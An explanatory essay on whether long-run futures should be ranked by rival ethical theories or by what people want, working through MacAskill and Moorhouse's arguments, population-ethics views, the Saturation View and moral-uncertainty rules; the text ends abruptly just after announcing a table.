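# Should Long-Run Futures Be Judged by Ethical Theories or by What People Want?

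## What are the two ways of judging a long-run future?

Philosophers and economists who ask how good the long-run future will be have to compare outcomes centuries or millions of years away. These outcomes differ in how many people exist, what their lives are like, and whether anyone is left. Comparing them requires a way to rank possible futures from worse to better. One approach, theory comparison, ranks the futures under each of several rival ethical theories. The other, preference modelling, uses evidence about what people want to build an explicit model of those wants.

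### A guaranteed utopia or a gamble

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of groups and cultures to live among. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

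Suppose humanity could either have this future for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The best feasible future is the one humanity would achieve at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse, who works with him at the research organisation Forethought, report that their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee. Many people would probably judge the same way at first, though such judgements may not be very firm, since the studies in Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) found that small changes in framing can shift what laypeople think about extinction.

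On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. The gamble then wins easily, because common-sense utopia uses the resources of one solar system and the best feasible future could use those of billions of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia* that the gamble would win even if the chance of success fell from 10% to 0.001%, and they end up thinking their first judgement was a mistake.

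Other theories put the guarantee back ahead of the gamble. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They then set common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on an unbounded view and at 0.8 on a bounded view, where value cannot rise above some ceiling. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how much the comparison depends on the theory. The gamble is worth 0.1 on both views (a tenth of 1 plus nine tenths of 0). It is therefore a thousand times as good as the guarantee on the unbounded view and an eighth as good on the bounded one, even though both views assume the same facts about each future.

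Someone modelling preferences would instead ask which option people would pick, whose answers to include, and whether people would stick to their answers after thinking hard about the size of the universe. If nearly everyone stayed with the guarantee, that would be some reason to favour it, regardless of what a linear view implies. How strong a reason depends on the role preferences are meant to play in the argument.

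### How gambles give "twice as good" a meaning

In this literature, an outcome is a complete way things could turn out. A prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability on each. A value function gives each outcome a number, so that one can rank outcomes and prospects.

Weighing gambles requires numbers that show how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin-flip gambles, one over outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other over outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, the 5 can be relabeled as a 10 without changing that order, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

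Gambles are the standard way to measure how much more someone likes one option than another. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, with the odds adjusted until they like both options equally. If the lottery then gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

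MacAskill and Moorhouse do the same with futures. Put extinction at the bottom and the best feasible future at the top. A future is then twice as good as another if a 50–50 chance of it or extinction is exactly as good as having the other for certain. In symbols, with *v* for value:

½ · *v*(X) + ½ · *v*(extinction) = *v*(Y)

With *v*(extinction) set at 0, this makes *v*(X) twice *v*(Y). More generally, if a guaranteed future ties with a gamble that offers a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, the guaranteed future has the value *p*.

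Whether one future is twice as good as another depends on where the zero is set. Suppose the worst feasible future has a value of −1, and we move the zero down to that point, which adds 1 to every value. Two futures valued at 0.5 and 1 are now valued at 1.5 and 2, so the better one is no longer twice as good. The ranking of gambles stays the same. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise changes their ratios but not their order.

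John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which rankings allow a scale of this kind. The ranking has to satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** any two prospects compare, so that one is better or they tie.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** for an outcome ranked between two others, some gamble on those two ties with it.
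- **Independence:** whatever two gambles have in common makes no difference to which is better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern meant their theorem to apply to one person's preferences. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) applies it to an impartial ranking of prospects as better or worse. The same mathematics therefore works for both approaches, giving a utility function when applied to a person's preferences and a value function for the future when applied to an ethical theory's ranking.

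Saying that common-sense utopia has a value below 0.1 means the same as saying that the 10% gamble is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. The number is therefore not an independent reason to prefer the gamble. Someone who judges the guarantee better values common-sense utopia above 0.1, whatever percentage they would have guessed if asked. Likewise, the claim that some pleasant future "loses 99.99% of achievable value" is a judgment about gambles rather than a measurement, and it needs a separate argument to support it.

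The scale has limits too. It can't represent some reasonable moral views, on which certain pairs of outcomes are incomparable, or some ordinary preferences. In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the $2,400 prize is removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500. Many of the same people then choose the larger prize. This switch violates independence, so no utility function of the usual kind can represent both choices. A guaranteed utopia may appeal to people partly because they like certainty itself, and people disagree about whether that is irrational.

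Even where each person's preferences can be put on a scale, those scales do not determine how to add preferences across people. Two people can rank every lottery identically while one cares enormously about the result and the other hardly at all.

### Different people, different preferences

The two options in the opening choice differ in who would ever live. Population ethics compares outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. The online textbook article *Population Ethics* introduces the field with the question of whether having children whose lives will go well makes the world better. The total view ranks populations by their sum of wellbeing, so its answer is yes, other things equal. Other theories give different answers, and the difference matters a great deal when one future holds a hundred billion people at a time and another could hold vastly more.

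"What people want" can refer to stated or revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people say they would choose or favour when asked, while revealed preferences are what their actual choices imply they want. Nobody has ever had to choose between a solar system and a galaxy, so revealed preferences about the far future have to come from smaller choices, such as how people save, vote and give to charity.

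*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five things that make people's choices more likely to depart from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between the present and the future. At least three of these (complexity, limited experience and trade-offs over time) are present in almost any decision about the long-run future.

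An idealised preference is what someone would want with more information, clearer reasoning or longer reflection. The idealising can be mild or extreme. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. A survey that explains the options well might measure informed preferences, but someone always has to reconstruct ideal ones.

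### Three uses of facts about preferences

People who agree that preferences matter for judging the future can mean quite different things by that, and what "the primary basis" means depends on which of these they have in mind.

One use of people's preferences is forecasting, since what people want, together with how much power they have, helps to predict what they will do. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people's motives, and trade between people with different aims, might lead society to a near-best future even if such futures are rare among the possibilities. They point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed to build them. Preferences are the primary basis for a forecast if they are its main input. Foolish and cruel preferences count as much as wise ones, as long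 as people act on them. The forecast doesn't show whether the predicted future would be good.

A second use treats preferences as evidence about what is good. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has proposed an account of this kind for wellbeing. If people are trying to benefit themselves, and are good judges of what benefits them, then their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them. Hersch explains in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?* that this account is attractive because policy-makers would not have to settle what wellbeing consists in. Calling preferences the primary basis here means that they outweigh the other evidence, including philosophical argument. One can still overrule them by showing that people were misinformed or were not trying to benefit themselves.

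Ethical theorists rely on something similar, perhaps more than they say. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill rejects several implications of the total view largely because he finds them very unintuitive, and he constructs a new theory to avoid them. He is using his considered judgement as evidence, but it is one philosopher's judgement about what is better, whereas a preference modeller would want to know what many people favour.

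In the third use, preferences themselves make an outcome good or a decision legitimate. A question from Plato's *Euthyphro* separates the first of these claims from the evidential use: do we prefer a thing because it is good for us, or is it good for us because we prefer it? Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, gives the example of a severely depressed person who wants above all to stay in bed and be left alone. Someone who treats preferences as evidence will say that this preference is poor evidence, since depression distorts judgement. Someone who thinks that satisfying actual preferences makes a life go well has to accept that staying in bed is best for that person, or else move to idealised preferences. If preferences make outcomes good, then calling them the primary basis means that there is no deeper fact for people's preferences to be mistaken about. But this view is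 itself an ethical theory, so any comparison of theories should include it as a rival, and it still needs an account of people who exist in only one of the futures.

Whether a future is good is a separate question from whether it is legitimate to bring it about. A person could believe that the 10% gamble is the better prospect and still think it monstrous to impose it on billions of people who would refuse. MacAskill says that hoping for a gamble does not commit anyone to choosing it, since taking large risks on behalf of others may be wrong. He also leaves aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. If the question is legitimacy, calling preferences the primary basis means that they determine what anyone may do, and they could determine that without ranking the futures.

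In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasts preference utilitarianism with what he calls dealism. Preference utilitarianism holds that it is morally right to give everyone more of what they want. A dealist adviser looks for bargains that get people more of what they want, without claiming that the bargains are morally good.

### Who leans which way

Population ethicists mostly compare ethical theories, as do many longtermist philosophers, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. Many economists judge by what people want, as do social-choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and moral subjectivists, who think that nothing is valuable unless somebody values it. Cost-benefit analysis, for instance, measures welfare by preference satisfaction and infers preferences from what people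 are willing to pay, a practice that Hausman and McPherson (2009) criticise in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. The two camps have disagreed over how heavily to discount the harms of climate change. But the two approaches can overlap. MacAskill writes as though some moral view were correct, but says that readers who doubt this can usually substitute the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. For those readers, comparing theories becomes a way of finding out what they would want.

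## How does comparing ethical theories rank futures?

Comparing ethical theories starts with writing each plausible theory as a value function. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask what share of likely futures comes near the best feasible one. Their scale runs from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best feasible future). A future that scores above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one that scores above 0.9 is a "eutopia".

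Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory *fussy* if few likely futures score above 0.5 on it, and *easygoing* if many do. They judge what is likely by assuming that humanity survives, and that people try no harder than they do today to work out what would be best and bring it about. A theory would be fussy if the future had less than about a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5 on it. The future could still go well by a fussy theory, since people might aim at a narrow target and hit it, as aircraft designers do. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the target is narrow, but they don't calculate the chance for any real theory.

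Which theory is right affects whether preventing extinction is worth more than improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes this century, but that a surviving civilisation would probably achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. But if an easygoing theory were right and surviving futures averaged 90% of the best feasible value, removing the risk would add 0.18 and improving surviving futures would add 0.08.

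### Three ways to score a population

Theories disagree sharply about population size. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2025) compares ten people, each at wellbeing 10 (a decent life), with 101 people, each at wellbeing 1 (bare survival in poverty). *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives general formulas for the three views below. The critical level of 2 and the ceiling of 50 are arbitrary choices for this example.

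| View | How to score a population of *n* people | Ten people at 10 | 101 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's wellbeing | 100 | 101 |
| Critical-level | Subtract 2 from each person's wellbeing, then add up | 80 | −101 |
| Variable-value | Multiply average wellbeing by 50*n*/(*n* + 50) | 83 | 33 |

The total view ranks populations by their total wellbeing, so a larger population can be better even if each person in it is worse off. This implies that for every population of excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

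A critical-level view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above the critical level. But if that level is 2, adding a hundred people with wellbeing of 1 lowers total value by 100, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 12. On this view, it is therefore better to create one miserable life than a hundred slightly good ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

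On a variable-value view, each extra person counts for less as the population grows. No population at a wellbeing of 1 can score above 50, so the ten people at 10 rank above any number of people at 1. But the view again leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, since adding one person at −1 to the original ten gives a score of 81, while adding a hundred people at 1 gives 62.5.

With fixed resources, the best future on the total view might contain vast numbers of people with fairly modest lives, and a small population with splendid lives would have only a small fraction of that future's value. The reverse could be true on the other two views. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that on a critical-level view, a future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings might even be worse than nothing.

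Impossibility theorems show that nobody can fix all of this with a cleverer formula. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no theory avoids both conclusions while meeting certain other attractive conditions. Sakamoto proves a version that is easy to follow. Suppose that:

- adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones;
- tiny changes in wellbeing never cause jumps in the ranking;
- sharing a given total equally is never worse than sharing it unequally;
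- if everyone has the same wellbeing, more of it is better;
- a large enough gain for everyone else can make up for adding one person at zero.

Suppose everyone in a happy population becomes much happier and one person with zero wellbeing is added. By the last condition, the new population can be at least as good as the original. The first two conditions together imply that adding a million more people at zero then makes no difference. If the wellbeing is now shared equally, everyone ends up barely above zero, yet the result is at least as good as the original population, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again.

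Sakamoto shows that giving up the last condition removes the contradiction, and constructs a ranking that avoids both conclusions. But in that ranking, adding one person with zero wellbeing to a very happy population can sharply reduce its value, and Sakamoto doesn't consider this an acceptable solution. The theorems narrow the options, but people still have to decide which condition to give up.

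### Why most theories come out fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort theories by how the maximum achievable value grows with resources, without trying to settle which population theory is right. They argue that almost every kind of theory is fussy. They set aside theories on which value grows faster than resources, or grows ever more slowly but without limit, because they consider these less plausible and fussier than the linear and bounded views.

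On a linear view, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources within reach. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future if the rest went to waste. Scale alone may not make a mostly-great future unlikely, because Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will probably settle other star systems anyway. They also need the premise that the best uses of resources produce far more value than nearly all other uses.

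Moorhouse and MacAskill have only suggestive evidence that the distribution of value is fat-tailed, with a few cases far exceeding the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are all distributed this way. Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky both wrote of moments they would have traded years of life for, although Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect them of exaggerating. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a factor of two isn't enough to make a linear view very fussy, since a civilisation devoted entirely to something half as good as the best would still reach 0.5. Someone who thinks that many kinds of flourishing life come within a factor of two of the best can therefore accept a linear view and deny that it's very fussy. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that being unsure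 whether the distribution is fat-tailed is enough to make one's expected distribution fat-tailed. That makes the premise harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much of the tail likely futures would miss.

Linear views also favour gambles that seem reckless, which is one reason to put a ceiling on value. The effect of a ceiling depends on what it applies to. Suppose it applies to the whole universe, and that a universe containing *x* units of good things has the value *x*/(*x* + 100). If humanity is alone, doubling its contribution from 100 units to 200 raises the value from 0.5 to 0.67. But if the rest of the universe already contains a million units, doubling humanity's contribution also doubles the difference it makes, to within about one part in ten thousand, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. A ceiling on the value of the universe therefore makes little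 practical difference, and the view is as hard to satisfy as a linear one.

Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for theories that aren't simple sums. For example, suppose ten people have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a hundred people at 1.5. If average wellbeing is what matters, raising the ten is better, because the average is then 2 rather than about 1.45. But if five other people exist at zero whatever we choose, the averages become 1.33 and 1.39, so adding the hundred is better. As the unaffected population grows, the rankings given by both average and variable-value views converge to those of a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average wellbeing.

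Tarsney and Thomas cautiously estimate the unaffected population at about 6.6 × 10¹⁷, counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. That is easily enough to reverse some choices. But they also cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a spacefaring civilisation could support at least 10³² century-long lives. The value of humanity's future becomes proportional to its size only if the unaffected population is large compared with that future. Earth's past animals are too few, so the argument depends on there being a great many beings elsewhere in the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such beings very likely exist, because on leading cosmological theories the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite.

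One way to resist is to count only the people and animals that our actions could causally affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. This restriction can also give two people who hold the same theory conflicting aims, because they act at different times and so leave out different populations.

Another way is to put the ceiling on humanity's own contribution, but this can lead someone to reject a plainly better prospect. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances, and humanity could do something that would turn a 0 into an 11 and a 10 into a 0. The universe would then have an even chance of being worth 0 or 11 instead of 0 or 10. But humanity's contribution would be either +11 or −10, and someone who gives diminishing weight to larger contributions may turn the opportunity down.

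Even for people who can live with that, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. With *g* for the quantity of goods and *b* for the quantity of bads, there are two possibilities:

- **Separately:** *v* = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*), so goods and bads each have their own ceiling.
- **Jointly:** *v* = *f*(*g* − *b*), so bads cancel goods before the ceiling applies.

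One future has ten units of good and one of bad, and another has five units of good and no bad. If *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), adding separately, by applying *f* to the good and the bad and then subtracting, gives 0.41 for the first future and 0.83 for the second, so the smaller, flawless future is much better. Adding jointly, by subtracting the bad from the good before applying *f*, gives 0.90 and 0.83, so the larger future is better.

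If goods and bads are added up separately, tiny flaws can greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling on goods. If bads work symmetrically, one star system's worth of them gets halfway to the ceiling on bads and cancels half of all achievable value. A civilisation spread across every star it could reach would then fall below 0.5 if it devoted as little as one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things. One can resist this step by rejecting the symmetry, for instance by setting a much lower ceiling on bads than on goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the opposite asymmetry more natural, and it makes the view even fussier.

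Joint addition is the only view they accept as easygoing, but they reject it for other reasons. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things and one common-sense utopia would count as mostly great. Without the utopia, it would be no better than extinction. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view may favour extinction.

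In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, OscarD suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a concave function of population size. One more happy galaxy would then barely change the value of a future that already had many. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the tipping problem, but pointed out that it is a variable-value view and becomes linear in practice unless it is applied only to humanity's contribution. He added that it too would probably favour near-term extinction.

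The argument is weakest at the end, where it depends on which intuitions to trust. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the strong intuition that favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia, partly because of intuitions about millions of galaxies of suffering. A reader could reasonably be more confident in the first intuition. They also describe the easygoing views as a "narrow slice" of all possible views, but a person could still have most of their confidence in that slice, because the number of views on each side is a poor guide to how likely each side is to be right.

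### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a less technical argument, based on how much damage a single mistake can do. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals a year now live miserable lives. A rich and contented future society could make mistakes its members would be just as unlikely to notice. It might treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or give them votes and lose what was distinctively valuable about human civilisation. It might fill the universe with blissful beings who have no friends or knowledge, when those things matter, or choose not to create such beings when only bliss matters.

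In one model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the other has an average score of 0.74 but a value of about 0.07.

With five factors, the mean value is ½ to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and half fall below 0.01. In this example, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the future at the 99.9th percentile, which scores about 0.48, as the best feasible one. Elsewhere in the essay they use the 99.99th percentile, which would score about 0.64 here. About 1.6% of futures reach half of the lower benchmark and about 0.6% reach half of the higher one, so the 1% threshold for fussiness falls between these two percentages in the toy model.

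Most of the pessimism comes from multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, about 62% of futures would reach half the value of the one at the 99.99th percentile. The pessimism also depends on assuming that the factors are independent. If all five rose and fell together, the mean of their product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, even though no single factor had improved. Multiplying makes sense for some goods, since freedom may be worth little to someone in constant agony, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't show that it makes sense for everything on their list.

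The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary. If value is extremely fragile, there is a lot of room for improvement, but whatever anyone does will leave many other factors wrong. Raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum is a tenfold improvement but still achieves almost nothing. There is far more to gain in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining lead people to get things right in general, and where the main danger is something like a permanent dictatorship preventing this.

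The toy model supports his claim. Perfecting one factor doubles the expected value, however many factors there are. With five factors, the expected value rises from 0.03 to 0.06, and with a hundred, it rises from about 10⁻³⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

MacAskill replied that whether Shulman is right depends on the number of factors. Shulman is right if there are a hundred, but may not be if there are five. Efforts to improve the future could be valuable in worlds where society has already got all but one factor right, or they could improve many factors at once. This is a fair answer, but it makes the case for such work depend on a number nobody knows.

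He accepts Shulman's argument, and makes a similar one himself, if a great future is easy to reach because future people will converge on the right values. He doesn't accept it if the reason is that an easygoing theory is true, because getting to 100% on an easygoing theory might not be worth as much as getting to 100% on a fussy one. Comparing the two requires a common scale for theories.

### Building a theory: the Saturation View

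Philosophers can also design new theories. MacAskill developed the Saturation View with Tarsney and published it as a Forethought draft in April 2026. It is a good example because he is open about how he chose its parts.

He set out to avoid four implications of the total view. On that view, a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus enough lives that are barely worth living. A minuscule chance of something sufficiently good beats a guaranteed paradise, which is known as fanaticism. Totals stop making sense when the universe contains infinitely many lives. And the best way to use a fixed stock of resources is to copy the same few lives over and over, which he calls the monoculture problem.

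MacAskill concentrates on the last of these. He compares a vast population of very different people, all with excellent lives, to a population of the same size made up of identical copies of the happiest of them. He thinks the varied world is better, but two principles together imply the opposite. Under the Pareto principle, a world becomes better if some people are made better off and no one is made worse off, so raising everyone in the varied world to the level of the happiest person would improve it. The improved world would have the same distribution of wellbeing as the world of copies, so the two would be equally good if only levels of wellbeing matter (anonymity). The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. Anyone who disagrees has to restrict at least one of the two principles, and MacAskill restricts both to comparisons that hold variety fixed.

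In MacAskill's theory, experiences have types, and the types form a landscape in which similar ones are close together. Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own spot and to nearby spots, in proportion to its wellbeing. The value of a spot rises with its intensity but levels off below a ceiling. In a simplified version, a spot with intensity *x* has the value *x*/(*x* + 1), so two units of intensity in one spot are worth 0.67, while one unit in each of two spots is worth 1. MacAskill's toy landscape has nine spots. Copies of a single type add intensity to at most six of them, so their total value stays below 6 however many copies there are, while the value of a varied population can approach 9.

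Because total value has a ceiling, tiny chances of enormous value can't dominate the ranking. If a guaranteed outcome has value *v* and the ceiling is *V*, a gamble that otherwise yields nothing can't be better unless its chance of success exceeds *v*/*V*. The ceiling also gives infinite worlds a finite value.

MacAskill avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by also stipulating that barely positive experiences can light up only a limited part of the landscape, so no number of them can match a world of rich ones. He defends this partly on the grounds that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to come in barely positive forms. But he also says that he chose this structure to produce an attractive theory, and that the conclusion's repugnance is itself a reason to accept the assumption.

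Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's forum post, called the assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely positive lives might be more varied than very good ones. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling, when a logarithm would also make each additional copy add less value. With a logarithm, the Repugnant Conclusion would return, but only with far larger populations. Both objections seem right that MacAskill built the theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. That may be fine if intuitions are good evidence, but then avoiding the conclusion is not further evidence for the theory.

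Another commenter, on the EA Forum's copy, described lives full of complex and unique experiences, some wonderful and some terrible, that almost cancel out. In his draft, MacAskill accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with such "rollercoaster" lives. He doesn't find this version repugnant, and he is commissioning research into whether other people do.

Lammens also thinks the starting intuition counts variety twice. People dislike monotony because it makes their lives worse, but the example already fixes how well everyone's life goes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the extra variety. In his response to comments, MacAskill says that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any independent value in art or nature. He adds that most people wouldn't want to spend a very long life repeating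 their single best moment, even if they could never get bored. Lammens doubts that anyone can imagine never getting bored, so this preference may be weak evidence for the intuition.

Another problem is that the value of a new life depends on who else exists. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* raises the general worry that, on some theories, which of two additions is better can depend on the population they are added to. On the Saturation View, only similar experiences interfere with each other, so ancient Egyptians usually won't affect the value of a new life. But in an infinite universe, every part of the landscape of experiences may already be full. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a world, where on the simplest version of his theory nothing good we do would add any value. He leans towards a version that uses infinitesimal numbers, so that good acts still add some value.

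The view doesn't make eutopia any easier to reach. MacAskill thinks that a future of joyful and very diverse lives could still capture only a small fraction of possible value if all of them were recognisably human, because so many other possible kinds of life would never exist.

MacAskill regards the handling of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. If the disvalue of suffering levels off in the same way as the value of happiness, a spot with a suffering intensity of 999 has a disvalue of 0.999. Making the suffering ten times as intense, at 9,999, raises the disvalue by only 0.0009, to 0.9999. One faint pleasure of a new kind, with an intensity of 0.001, adds slightly more value than that. Adding both the suffering and the pleasure would therefore improve the world, which MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem.

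He could let suffering add up without limit, but then his theory would be fanatical again. A guarantee of enormous suffering could be better than near-certain bliss with a minuscule chance of even more suffering. He also argues that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has equally ugly implications for people who maximise expected value. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. They can do something that would create one barely good life if it is empty, but a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. Such a theory implies that they should do it if the existing suffering is great enough.

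MacAskill can set the limit on disvalue so far down that extra suffering would count for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies, where he thinks intuitions may be unreliable. But as Tobias Häberli pointed out in a comment on Forethought's forum post, the Repugnant Conclusion also relies on intuitions about enormous populations, so if those intuitions count against the total view, they should count against the Saturation View as well.

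## How are rival theories weighed when none is certain?

The impossibility theorems show that every theory of population ethics has at least one unattractive implication. Greaves and Ord argue in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) that people should therefore stay unsure which theory is right. They still have to make choices while unsure, and whether they should prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best feasible future may depend on how they combine the theories they find plausible.

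### Following one theory

The simplest rule is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely to be right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord object that this rule depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a linear view and 40% confident in a bounded one. They follow the linear view and prefer the gamble. Then they notice that the linear view has two versions, one that counts only happiness and one that also counts knowledge and friendship. They are 30% confident in each, so the bounded view is now the theory they find most likely. Under the rule they should now choose the guarantee, although they are still 60% confident that the gamble is better.

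The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a version of the rule that people should follow their favourite theory, proposed counting two theories as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ. Under this proposal, small variations in a theory usually still count as separate theories. Suppose someone is 98% sure that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people, but divides that confidence equally among 98 formulas for how much more. Each formula then gets 1%. If their other 2% is in utilitarianism, which gives equal benefits equal weight, then utilitarianism is their favourite theory.

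One could instead choose the option most likely to be right, regardless of how many theories support it. This solves the counting problem but doesn't account for how much is at stake. Under this rule, someone who is 51% sure that an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49% sure that it is gravely wrong, would do it.

### Multiplying and adding

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a rule that takes stakes into account, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. A person's credence in a theory is how likely they think it is to be right, and an option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is right. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in the theory, and adds up the results. With *p* for credence and *v* for choiceworthiness, the score of option A is:

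*p*₁ · *v*₁(A) + *p*₂ · *v*₂(A) + …

For theories that only rank futures, *v* can be the value function.

The main argument for this rule is that it treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about anything else. It makes sense to assign a probability to a moral theory even if the theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, just as it does for the claim that the thousandth digit of π is a 7. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that someone who hasn't worked out the digit should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.

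Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that a gambler can count every possible result in dollars, but moral theories don't come with a common unit, so the comparison fails.

This matters because the result can depend on the units. The total view gives ten people at wellbeing 10 a score of 100 and 101 people at wellbeing 1 a score of 101, while the variable-value view from the earlier example gives them 83 and 33. For someone with 90% credence in the total view and 10% in the variable-value view, the expected scores are about 98 and 94, which favor the ten people. But multiplying all the total view's scores by ten would represent that view equally well, since its ranking of gambles would stay the same. The expected scores would then be about 908 and 912, which favor the 101 people.

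### Three views and three ways to scale them

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with larger stakes, in which someone divides their credence equally among three utilitarian views. One view places no bounds on value, another places both an upper and a lower bound on it, and the third places only an upper bound.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
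| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future counts the same on every view, common-sense utopia has an average value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. (The essay gives 54%, but its figures average to 53%.) Guaranteed common-sense utopia is then much better than the 10% gamble.

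Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare a safety option with an upside option. The safety option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. On the unbounded view, the upside option has the higher expected value, at 0.6 against 0.05. On the view with both a ceiling and a floor, the safety option has the higher expected value, at 0.77 against 0.6. The safety option is also higher on the ceiling-only view, at 0.77 against −999.3.

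The combined ranking depends on how one scales the three views. Scores in the table below are comparable only within a row.

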